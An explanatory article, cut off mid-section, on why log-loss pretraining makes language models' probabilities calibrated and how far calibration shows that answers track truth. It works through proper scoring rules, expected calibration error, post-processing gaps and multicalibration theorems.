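# Calibration in pretrained language models: why log-loss training produces it and what it shows about truth

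## Calibration, log loss and the question about truth

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Developers train it on a large body of writing, adjusting it until it predicts that writing well. Nothing in this stage marks a statement as true or false. Even so, the model's probabilities are often calibrated, meaning that they match how often its answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers that get a probability of 70% are correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration in nearly all the tested models that had no training beyond text prediction and that answered directly, without writing out their reasoning first.

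They also remark that nobody had a prior reason to expect calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the training text "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". Training rewards a model for predicting these errors along with everything else. Calibration therefore needs an explanation. A harder question is how far calibration, once explained, still counts as evidence that a model's answers depend on the truth.

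### How a model gets its probabilities

Language models handle text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters, often a word or part of one. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. In next-token prediction, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probabilities sum to one. After "The capital of France is" it might put 0.9 on "Paris" and spread the rest over "a", "the", "located" and thousands of others. To generate text, a program draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

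Multiplying the probabilities that a next-token predictor assigns to each token in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a next-token predictor is therefore mathematically equivalent to a probability distribution over entire documents, ignoring how much computation they require.

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, and its objective is to make the log loss small. For a text of *n* tokens,

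$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $x_i$ is the token that actually came next and $p$ is the probability the model gave it on the basis of the tokens before it. (Machine-learning papers also use the name cross-entropy.) With natural logarithms, a token that had probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, one that had 0.5 adds 0.7, and one that had 0.01 adds 4.6. Confident misses are expensive. But a miss here is a miss about text: where a document has the wrong year for a battle, the loss goes down as the model's probability for the wrong year goes up.

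Theorists treat the training documents as samples from a probability distribution over text, called the training distribution, and ask how closely the model matches it. Pretraining produces a base model. Most people never use one directly, because companies then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers, human preferences or reinforcement learning (training on rewards for the model's outputs). Some of these methods no longer minimize log loss, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records that calibration got worse at this stage. The effects of log loss are therefore easier to study in base models.

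### What calibration means

Suppose a model answers a set of questions, and each answer comes with a probability $v$, its confidence. The model has confidence calibration on that set if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = v) = v \quad \text{for every } v.$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates calibration with 100 predictions, each at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The idea comes from forecasting. Philip Dawid's 1982 standard for a weather forecaster was that it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses.

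The definition doesn't specify where the confidence comes from. On a multiple-choice question, researchers use the probability that the model gives to the token "A", "B", "C" or "D". An open question is harder because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different token strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 answers to each question, group them by meaning and take the share of the largest group as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 amount to "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. Confidence calibration with answers grouped this way is called semantic calibration. In both cases, the confidence comes from the model's output distribution. A model may also generate a sentence such as "I am 70% sure", but that stated confidence need not match the distribution.

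In practice, an answer counts as "correct" if it agrees with a reference answer that people wrote down. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early large study of the subject, describes its standard as accepted truth in the wider world, "i.e. according to humans". The difference between accepted and actual truth doesn't matter for the capital of France, but it would matter for any question whose accepted answer is mistaken.

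### Reading a reliability diagram

Calibration is usually shown in a reliability diagram, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the fraction of correct answers on the vertical axis. A finite test rarely contains many answers with exactly the same confidence, so researchers group the answers into ranges of confidence, called bins, and plot one point per bin. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the model was overconfident, because fewer answers were correct than its confidence implied, and a point above it means the model was underconfident.

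*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares the calibration of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice material for the United States medical licensing examination. When GPT-4 gave its chosen options an average probability of 0.96, they were right 93% of the time, so it was slightly overconfident. At a similar confidence, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time. A user who saw only the probability could not have known which accuracy to expect.

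To reduce the diagram to one number, researchers take the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin and average the gaps, weighting each bin by how many answers it holds. This is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins, and $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. In that bin, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the fraction of answers that are correct and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ is the mean confidence. The table shows the calculation for twenty invented answers, with bins of width 0.2 (the lowest bin is empty).

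| Bin | Confidences | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.50 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.65, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.70 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 | 5 of 7 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.065 |

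The last column sums to an ECE of 0.10, or 10%. No point lies above the diagonal, so this imaginary model is overconfident, and most of the error comes from its most confident answers. For comparison, *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 21.2% for GPT-4o, a post-trained model. A correction that uses the probabilities of a much smaller pretrained model reduces this to 7.0%.

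Twenty answers are far too few for a real test. The first row has four answers, and 30% of four is not a whole number, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap there. In the last row, a model whose answers each had a 90% chance of being right would still get five or fewer of seven right about 15% of the time. The choice of bins also affects the figure. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. Guo and colleagues also warn that a reliability diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so a point far off the diagonal may rest on a handful of cases.

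### Tokens, answers and whole outputs

Language models can have different kinds of calibration, and a result about one kind does not automatically hold for another. Token calibration compares the model's next-token probabilities with the tokens that follow in text. Confidence calibration, which includes semantic calibration, compares the probability of an answer with how often such answers are correct.

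Kalai and Vempala introduced generative calibration, which applies to everything a model generates and requires no questions or answer key. A model is calibrated in this sense if, at each probability level, all the pieces of information it generates with about that probability make up the same total share of its output as of the training distribution. Kalai and Vempala use this definition to argue that a calibrated model must generate some falsehoods.

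They illustrate why the level matters with the trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two words before it. Trigram models are naturally calibrated on tokens but produce mostly gibberish, so we can learn next to nothing about facts from their token calibration.

### Accuracy and truth-tracking

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, while calibration is how closely that share matches the model's confidence at each level of confidence. A model that assigned a confidence of 0.55 to each of the twenty answers in the table would have a calibration error of zero but still be wrong on nine of them.

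Truth-tracking is a stronger property than either. A model tracks the truth on a subject if its answers depend on what is true, and not only on what people commonly write, so that they would differ if the facts differed. This is a working definition, and philosophers have rival accounts of tracking. If most websites attribute a saying to the wrong author, a model whose answer depends only on what people commonly write will name that author too, with a confidence that reflects how many websites do so. On most questions the common answer is true, so the two kinds of dependence produce the same output and are hard to tell apart.

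### The argument from log loss to truth

One can nevertheless build an argument from the training objective to calibration about truth. It has five steps.

1. Log loss has its lowest expected value when the model's probabilities equal the true probabilities of the text.
2. Pretraining comes close enough to that minimum to remove simple miscalibration.
3. The result carries over from tokens to answers.
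4. On the questions tested, the proportions found in text agree with the truth.
5. So the model is calibrated about truth.

Log loss is provably a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. For a language model, these are the probabilities of what comes next in the text, and they would be just as true if all the text were fiction.

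No real model reaches the minimum, and the theorem does not settle whether training gets close enough, which is an empirical question. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that logistic regression, a simple and widely used statistical model, can be badly miscalibrated even at its own lowest log loss. Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017, large neural networks also trained with log loss, had average confidence well above their accuracy. There is reason to expect better from language models, because a simple adjustment to miscalibrated probabilities can lower the loss. If answers at 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce the loss, and a long enough training run should already have found that adjustment. A model satisfies local loss optimality when no such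 simple adjustment would lower its loss on new data.

"Simple" can mean very simple here. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a correction with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$: it replaces the probability $p$ of the model's most likely token by

$$g(p) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\ell + b)}}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and rescales the other tokens so that everything still sums to one. With $a=1$ and $b=0$ nothing changes. If other values lower the loss on fresh text, the model's top-token probabilities had a miscalibration that training failed to remove. The converse is weaker, since this correction leaves the other tokens' relative probabilities alone and so cannot detect errors in them.

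The trigram example shows why the step from tokens to answers is difficult. To lower its confidence in "Paris", a model has to adjust the probability of every sentence that gives the answer "Paris", starting with the first token, before it has produced an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove part of the case that a pretrained model can do this and conjecture the rest, with experimental support.

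Calibration with respect to truth also depends on an assumption about how text relates to truth, which no property of log loss can guarantee. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to its answers on 100 questions, and the text that follows those questions agrees with the model on 70 of them. The model is perfectly calibrated with respect to the text. If the written answers are all true, as in a good quiz book, 70 of the model's answers are correct and it is also calibrated with respect to truth. But suppose that 20 of the 70 matching answers are popular errors and that the model is also wrong on the remaining 30. Then only 50 of its answers are correct, so the same model, with the same log loss, is overconfident about the truth by 20 percentage points.

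### What an expected result can show

If the argument holds, calibration about truth is roughly what one should expect from a well-pretrained model on ordinary questions, which limits its value as evidence that the model tracks the truth. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first. On questions where text and truth agree, a base model that tracks the truth and one that merely reproduces the proportions in its training text should both be calibrated. A good reliability diagram on those questions is therefore about equally probable for either model and does little to distinguish them.

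The diagram is informative because it could have come out badly, as it did for the image classifiers. A good result shows that training came close to its target and that the relevant text is fairly reliable. Being able to explain a measurement doesn't make it less useful. A mercury thermometer is a good instrument precisely because we can explain its reading by the temperature itself. A model's calibration, however, is explained by text, which depends partly on the facts, because people often look before they write, and partly on habit, copying and error. If training on such text produces calibration anyway, what can we learn from calibration about how far a model's answers depend on the facts?

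## Why minimizing log loss produces calibration

The usual explanation starts from the lowest log loss that any model could reach. Take one context, meaning the beginning of some text, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that token $x$ comes next in the training distribution. The model gives the same token probability $q(x)$. Its expected log loss in that context splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)=\underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{H(p)}+\underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{D(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

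The first part, $H(p)$, is the entropy of the data. It measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using $q$ when the text follows $p$. Since $\log z\le z-1$ for every positive $z$, with equality only at $z=1$,

$$-D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\le\sum_x p(x)\Bigl(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}-1\Bigr)\le 0.$$

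The extra loss is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. This is what makes log loss strictly proper.

I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952 as a way to pay forecasters that would encourage honest probabilities. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 how proper scores arise from convex functions, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery gave the theory its modern form in 2007. Squared loss, like log loss, is a proper score. A forecaster who reports $q$ for a yes-or-no event of probability $p$ incurs an expected extra squared loss of $(p-q)^2$, which is also zero only at $q=p$.

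The result carries over from single tokens to whole texts because the log loss of a text is the sum of its token losses. The extra loss on a document is the sum of the extra losses at each position, averaged over the contexts that occur in the training distribution. None of these terms can be negative, so the total is zero only if the model matches the next-token distribution in every context that occurs. Log loss does not constrain the model in contexts that never occur.

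A model at this minimum has perfect token calibration. In each context where it gives its most likely token a probability of 0.7, that token follows with probability 0.7, so the most likely token follows in 70% of all such contexts.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) still explain calibration this way in *Know When You're Wrong*, but add the condition that the training data must represent the task. They took Qwen3-4B, a small open model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it further with log loss, which reduced its average ECE across seven benchmarks from 0.163 to 0.034. The new training data covered those same benchmarks, with targets chosen to be correct. The result fits the theory, but pretraining text is not guaranteed to be correct.

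### A worked example: Canberra and Sydney

Suppose that in the training distribution the words "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" 70% of the time and with "Sydney" 30% of the time. (Other continuations are left out to keep the arithmetic short.) A model that gives "Canberra" probability $q$ has expected log loss

$$L(q)=-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q).$$

The slope of this function, $-0.7/q+0.3/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q=0.7$. The table gives the loss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

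| Probability for "Canberra" | Expected loss | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.78 |

A model that assigns 0.99 to "Canberra" has a lower loss than the calibrated model when the text continues with "Canberra", but only by about 0.35 nats. When the text continues with "Sydney", its loss is about 3.4 nats higher. Its average loss is therefore higher, even though "Sydney" appears less often.

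Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If a model's score were the probability it gave to the word that followed, its expected score would be $0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q$. This is highest at $q=1$, so training on that score would push every probability toward 0 or 1.

A forecaster scored on the truth should give "Canberra" a probability of 1, since Canberra is the capital. A model scored on this text would have infinite expected loss if it did the same, because it would give zero probability to "Sydney", which follows 30% of the time. Even a model that encoded every capital correctly would minimize its expected loss by giving "Sydney" a probability of 0.3 in this context, because log loss is a proper scoring rule for which word comes next, not for which answer is true.

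### Why the global minimum explains too little

Real models don't reach the minimum log loss because they have limited size, they learn from a finite sample, and training finds only an approximate solution. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the guarantee of calibration holds at the minimum with unlimited data, but that overfitting or a mismatch between the model and the data can break it in practice.

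The argument may still hold for a model that only comes near the minimum. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a rough bound. If a model's average loss is $D$ nats above the minimum, its probability for any chosen yes-or-no event differs from the true one by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ on average, and its calibration error is no larger than that. An extra loss of 0.02 nats therefore limits the calibration error to 0.10, but 0.5 nats limits it only to 0.50, which is almost no limit. We cannot calculate $D$ for a language model because nobody knows the entropy of written text, but $D$ is at least the difference between the model's loss and that of any better model on the same text.

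Calibration also does not improve steadily as the loss goes down. The logistic-regression example from Błasiok and colleagues shows this with one input, a number $x$, and two equally common labels. When the label is 0, $x$ is spread evenly between −3 and 1. When the label is 1, $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore a step function of $x$, equal to 0 below −1, 1/2 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1.

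Logistic regression can only fit an S-shaped curve $f(x)=1/(1+e^{-(ax+b)})$, so it can't represent a step function. The curve with the lowest log loss here has $a\approx1.45$ and $b=0$. It rises smoothly through the region where the label is 1 half the time and reaches about 0.81 at $x=1$. As a result, the label is 1 only half the time when the fitted model predicts 0.80, but always when it predicts 0.85. The losses for this example compare as follows.

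| Predictor | Expected log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Best logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| True probabilities | 0.35 | 0 |

The constant predictor also belongs to the logistic family, with $a=b=0$. It is perfectly calibrated, but loss minimization moves away from it because a miscalibrated curve that separates most of the cases has a much lower loss. The miscalibration comes from the set of functions that the model can express, since this minimization had unlimited data and a perfect optimizer.

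### A local condition for calibration

The logistic curve's output would be easy to improve, unlike that of the other two predictors in the table. Błasiok and colleagues build their theory on this idea. Let $f(x)$ be a predicted probability that a yes-or-no label $y$ equals 1. A post-processing function $\kappa$ takes the prediction, without seeing $x$, and returns a new prediction. Their Claim 2.1 is that, for any strictly proper loss, $f$ is perfectly calibrated if and only if no post-processing function lowers its expected loss.

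To prove this, first suppose that $f$ is calibrated. Among the cases where $f$ predicts $v$, the label is 1 in a fraction $v$ of them. Because the loss is proper, replacing $v$ with another prediction can't lower the expected loss on those cases. This holds for every $v$, so no $\kappa$ can lower the expected loss. If $f$ is not calibrated, let $\kappa$ replace each prediction $v$ with the actual frequency of 1s among the cases that received it. Because the loss is strictly proper, this lowers the expected loss wherever the frequency differs from $v$.

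For the logistic curve, that $\kappa$ maps predictions between 0.19 and 0.81 to 0.5, higher ones to 1 and lower ones to 0. This reduces the loss from 0.42 to 0.35. Logistic regression cannot produce this improvement, because applying $\kappa$ to a logistic curve does not give another logistic curve.

The same reasoning applies to a model that gives a probability of 0.9 to a large set of answers of which 70% are right. Its loss on the event of being right is 0.76 nats per answer, as in the Canberra table. Replacing 0.9 with 0.7 lowers the loss by about 0.15 nats, to 0.61. If such answers make up a tenth of the data, the average loss falls by about 0.015 nats. The model can achieve this by lowering one number, without any new information about the questions. Reducing the remaining 0.61 nats would be much harder, since the model would have to distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

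A model can therefore be calibrated without being close to the truth. Its loss may be far above the minimum, as long as the model satisfies local loss optimality, meaning that relabeling its own probabilities would not reduce its loss. "Local" refers to the predictors reachable by post-processing $f$, not to a point where the gradient of the training loss vanishes.

### From perfect to approximate calibration

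Claim 2.1 concerns perfect calibration and allows any $\kappa$, including functions that jump between nearby predictions. A neural network cannot easily imitate such jumps, and nobody expects perfect calibration from one. The main theorem therefore considers only gentle corrections of the form $\kappa(v)=v+\eta(v)$, where $\eta$ is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that $\eta(u)$ and $\eta(v)$ never differ by more than $u$ and $v$ do. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in loss that such a correction can achieve. For squared loss,

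$$\mathrm{pGap}(f)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-f(x))^2\bigr]-\inf_{\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\kappa(f(x)))^2\bigr].$$

The theorem also needs a measure of miscalibration that behaves well under small changes, and ECE does not. Consider two cases, equally common, one with label 0 and one with label 1. A model that predicts 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If its predictions shift to 0.49 for the first case and 0.51 for the second, each prediction now occurs with only one label, and the exact ECE jumps from 0 to 0.49. The smooth calibration error avoids the jump:

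$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)=\sup_{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\bigr],$$

where $\eta$ ranges over 1-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1. It is large when some smooth weighting of the predictions picks out cases whose outcomes lean consistently above or below them. In the example it comes to about 0.005. Like ECE, it is zero exactly when the model is perfectly calibrated.

Theorem 2.4 of Błasiok and colleagues ties the two quantities together, for every predictor and every distribution of data:

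$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2\;\le\;\mathrm{pGap}(f)\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f).$$

Both halves of the inequality follow from expanding the squared loss. Adding $\eta$ to the predictions changes the expected loss by $-2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-f)\eta]+\mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$. The first term is at most $2\,\mathrm{smCE}$ in size and the second is never negative, so no gentle correction can reduce the expected loss by more than $2\,\mathrm{smCE}$. For the other half, if some $\eta$ has $\mathbb{E}[(y-f)\eta]=\beta$, then adding $\beta\eta$ to the predictions reduces the expected loss by $2\beta^2-\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$, which is at least $\beta^2$ because $|\eta|\le 1$. A model that always predicts 0.9 for an event that happens 70% of the time has a smooth calibration error of 0.2 and a gap of 0.04, so it meets the left-hand bound exactly.

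The explanation of calibration relies on the left half, which shows that a model must be nearly calibrated if simple corrections can reduce its loss only slightly. Because the calibration error is squared, a gap of 0.01 guarantees only that the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires a gap of 0.0001. The right half shows that a small gap is also necessary for good calibration.

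Log loss requires one change. As a prediction approaches 0 or 1, a rare surprise becomes arbitrarily expensive, so a model can have a small calibration error and a huge post-processing gap. The corrections must therefore act on the logit, $t=\ln\frac{v}{1-v}$, which is the number a network computes just before converting it to a probability. With corrections that are 1-Lipschitz in $t$ and move it by at most 4, the corresponding result implies

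$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)\le\sqrt{\mathrm{pGap}/2}.$$

Pinsker's inequality gave a bound of the same form, with the model's whole extra loss $D$ in place of the gap. The new bound is an improvement because a language model's $D$ is unknown and may be large, while anyone with fresh text can estimate the gap, which is how much loss a simple correction would save.

The theorem covers yes-or-no labels, and other cases are left to later work. But it applies directly to one important event in token prediction, which is whether the model's most likely token comes next. The log loss on the full vocabulary equals the log loss on this yes-or-no question plus, when the answer is no, the loss from choosing among the other tokens. A correction that changes the top token's probability and rescales the others in proportion leaves the second part unchanged, so it changes the full token loss and the yes-or-no loss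 by the same amount. The two-number correction described earlier is of this kind. So if no such correction of the top token's logit lowers the loss on new text, the top-token probabilities are calibrated. Extending this from a token to a whole answer takes a separate argument.

### Why training might satisfy the condition

The theorem can explain calibration in trained networks only if their post-processing gaps are small. Błasiok and colleagues give three reasons to expect small gaps, but only one has a proof.

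The proved result is for structural risk minimization, an idealized procedure that finds the function $f$ with the lowest sum of expected loss and a complexity penalty, $\lambda\mu(f)$. The result assumes that the set of available functions contains every gentle correction of each of its members, and that a correction raises the complexity $\mu$ by at most 1. Correcting the chosen $f$ would therefore add at most $\lambda$ to the penalty. If a correction reduced the loss by more than $\lambda$, the corrected function would have a lower total, and the procedure would not have chosen $f$. So the gap is at most $\lambda$, and with squared loss the smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. The assumption is plausible for networks when complexity is measured by depth, since a few extra layers can compute a correction. Logistic regression does not satisfy it, which is consistent with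 its counterexample.

Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent rather than structural risk minimization. Stochastic gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples. Some theorists suspect that this procedure implicitly favors simple functions, as though it were minimizing a penalized loss. If they are right, and the implicit penalty is mild enough, the theorem extends to real networks, but nobody has identified the penalty.

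A heuristic argument relies on developers' incentive to lower loss. If a simple correction would noticeably lower a network's loss on new data, adding a few layers and retraining should achieve the same gain. Teams competing for the lowest loss would already have done this, so the network they release should have no such gain left. The argument assumes that retraining would find the correction.

The third idea is a conjecture about gradient descent. Once a deep network computes $f$, a small and easy change to its parameters may be enough to make it compute a corrected $f$, so training would have found that change before the end. Błasiok and colleagues describe this as informal and speculative, but it is the most relevant of the three ideas to ordinary pretraining, where nobody adds layers to fix calibration and no explicit penalty has the required form.

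The conjecture has a solid basis for the simplest correction, temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one number $T$. This lowers the model's confidence if $T$ is above 1 and raises it if $T$ is below 1. In most networks, the last layer computes the logits by multiplying internal features by a matrix of weights and perhaps adding constants. Dividing those weights and constants by $T$ has the same effect as dividing the logits, so gradient descent can change the temperature directly, without an added layer. If a different temperature would still lower the training loss noticeably, training has not finished.

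### Training data and new data

That last argument is about training loss, but the older image classifiers were miscalibrated on new images. A classifier is calibrated on new images only if no simple correction would lower its loss on them. Training doesn't guarantee this if the network has had many chances to memorize its examples.

Guo and colleagues describe how a network's log loss on new images can get worse while its error rate improves. Once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising the probabilities it gives its answers toward 1. It continues to make mistakes on new images, but now with high confidence. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the log loss on new images rose during the later part of training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

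Their results also show the post-processing gap directly. They used held-out images to choose one temperature for each network, then measured the loss on a separate test set. The table shows five networks on CIFAR-100, ordered by how much the temperature reduced the loss.

| Network | Error rate | Log loss | After temperature scaling | Saving | ECE before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet 5 | 44.92% | 1.6639 | 1.6560 | 0.0079 | 4.85% |
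| DenseNet 40 | 26.45% | 1.0134 | 0.9026 | 0.1108 | 10.37% |
| ResNet 110, stochastic depth | 24.91% | 1.1157 | 0.8613 | 0.2544 | 12.67% |
| Wide ResNet 32 | 28.00% | 1.3434 | 1.0565 | 0.2869 | 15.00% |
| ResNet 110 | 27.83% | 1.4978 | 1.0442 | 0.4536 | 16.53% |

LeNet, a small, older network, has the highest log loss and by far the most errors, yet it is the best calibrated. The networks rank in the same order by ECE as by saving, but not by log loss. The local theory predicts this pattern and the global argument does not, although the theorem covers only two labels and these networks choose among a hundred. For ResNet 110, changing a single number reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% without altering any of its answers.

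Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tested the explanation by separating the two sources of error:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}}\le\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}+\bigl|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}}-\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|.$$

They found the first term close to zero across architectures, sizes and training times, even for networks that still made many errors on their training images. The second term was no larger than the ordinary generalization gap, the difference between the error rates on test and training data. So a network that does about as well on new examples as on its training data should be calibrated on both. Both findings are empirical regularities, and Carrell and colleagues say neither holds universally.

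In their main experiment, they trained networks to distinguish cars from trucks, varying only the supply of data. The images came from a synthetic collection of millions. Some networks went through the same 10,000 images 100 times, while others received fresh images throughout. Early in training, a network that reused images had an ECE below 0.05 on both training and test images, even though its test error was above 20%. As it began to fit its 10,000 images exactly, its training ECE fell to zero and its test ECE climbed toward its test error, which is the ECE of a network that is certain of every answer. With fresh images, the test ECE stayed low throughout. Because the architecture and loss function were the same in both cases, this is the clearest evidence that repetition, not log loss, caused the overconfidence.

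Later image classifiers fit this account only in part. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families and found that several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. These included the Vision Transformer, which uses the same basic architecture as most language models, and BiT, a version of ResNet with large-scale pretraining. Błasiok and colleagues attribute the improvement to massive datasets, on which lowering the training loss is nearly the same as lowering the test loss.

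Minderer and colleagues, however, varied the amount of pretraining data for BiT from 1.3 million to 300 million images and saw no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, the ECE of one BiT model was 0.0185 with the smallest dataset, 0.0182 with the middle one and 0.0185 with the largest. They suspect that architecture matters more. The scaled figures are weak evidence against the memorization account, because temperature scaling removes most of the overconfidence that memorization would cause. All the BiT models also went through final training on the same 1.3 million images. But the effect was inconsistent before scaling too, which contradicts a simple rule that more data brings better calibration. Memorization explains the overconfidence in the controlled experiment and probably much of the overconfidence found in 2017, but the differences among later model families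 remain partly unexplained.

Błasiok and colleagues point out that many language models go through their training data only once. The loss on each document, measured before the model updates on it, is then a loss on new text. A correction that would reduce loss on new text would also reduce loss on the next training batch, so gradient descent pushes the model toward it. This removes the gap between training loss and loss on new data that affected the image classifiers. The advantage shrinks if developers repeat documents many times or if the collection contains many copies of the same passage.

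### Calibration within subgroups

A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated in every subject. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to all its answers in history and chemistry, the two subjects are equally common, and 90% of the history answers and 50% of the chemistry answers are right. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, because 70% of all its answers are right. A correction based only on the probability can't lower the loss, because it must give every answer the same value, and 0.7 is already the best single value. A correction that also uses the question could raise the history answers to 0.9 and lower the chemistry answers to 0.5, reducing the loss by about 0.10 nats per answer.

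Calibration that holds within many groups at once is called multicalibration. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, define it through auditors. An auditor is a function $c$ that sees both the input and the prediction and returns a number between −1 and 1. A predictor is multicalibrated to within $\gamma$ if

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}\bigl[c(x,f(x))\,(y-f(x))\bigr]\bigr|\le\gamma$$

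for every auditor in some chosen class. In the example, an auditor that returns 1 for history and −1 for chemistry gets 0.2, so the model fails for any smaller $\gamma$.

In the theorem, the auditors are all neural networks with $k$ nodes (the units that make up a network's layers), and the predictors are all networks with $n$ nodes. For all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ values of $n$, every predictor whose squared loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible for its size is multicalibrated to within $\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$. An appendix extends the result to log loss and other proper losses under mild conditions. These predictors may still be far from the true probabilities.

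The proof combines the predictor and the auditor into one larger network. If an auditor $c$ with $k$ nodes finds a violation of size $\beta$, adding $\beta c$ to the predictions lowers the squared loss by at least $\beta^2$. The corrected predictor is a neural network with $n+k+2$ nodes: $n from the original predictor, $k$ from the auditor, and two to keep the output between 0 and 1. So if the violation is large, a slightly larger network could do much better. That can't happen at many sizes, because the best achievable loss starts no higher than 1, never rises as networks grow and never falls below 0. It can drop by more than $\alpha$ over the next $k+2$ nodes at no more than $(k+2)/\alpha$ values of $n$, which the paper calls the unlucky sizes. At any other size, a predictor that is nearly the best for its size can't have such a large violation.

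With auditors of 1,000 nodes and $\alpha=0.01$, at most 100,200 network sizes are unlucky, and at every other size a loss-minimizing network is multicalibrated to within 0.1. A network with many millions of nodes would have an unlucky size only by coincidence, and adding a small penalty on size to the loss rules that out.

This result goes further than the theorem on post-processing, which doesn't cover groups, but it also assumes that data is unlimited and that the predictor is close to the best network of its size. It doesn't establish that gradient descent finds such a network. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that training on a single pass through the data, as with most large language models, may come reasonably close to having unlimited data. They warn against concluding that minimizing loss automatically makes a model fair to every group, and when they wrote, they knew of no experiment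 that had measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets.

The guarantee is also weak for small groups, because $\gamma$ limits a group's average error multiplied by its share of the data. With $\gamma=0.1$, a group that makes up half the data can be off by at most 20 percentage points on average, but the theorem allows any error for a group that makes up 1%. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.0005 would limit the smaller group's error to 5 points, but with auditors of 1,000 nodes it would also raise the number of possible unlucky sizes to about four billion.

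## From calibrated tokens to calibrated answers

The theory so far covers yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a model's most likely token comes next. But most answers are several tokens long, and readers care about what an answer claims rather than how it is worded. Calibrated token probabilities do not guarantee calibrated probabilities for those claims.

### Why token calibration is not enough

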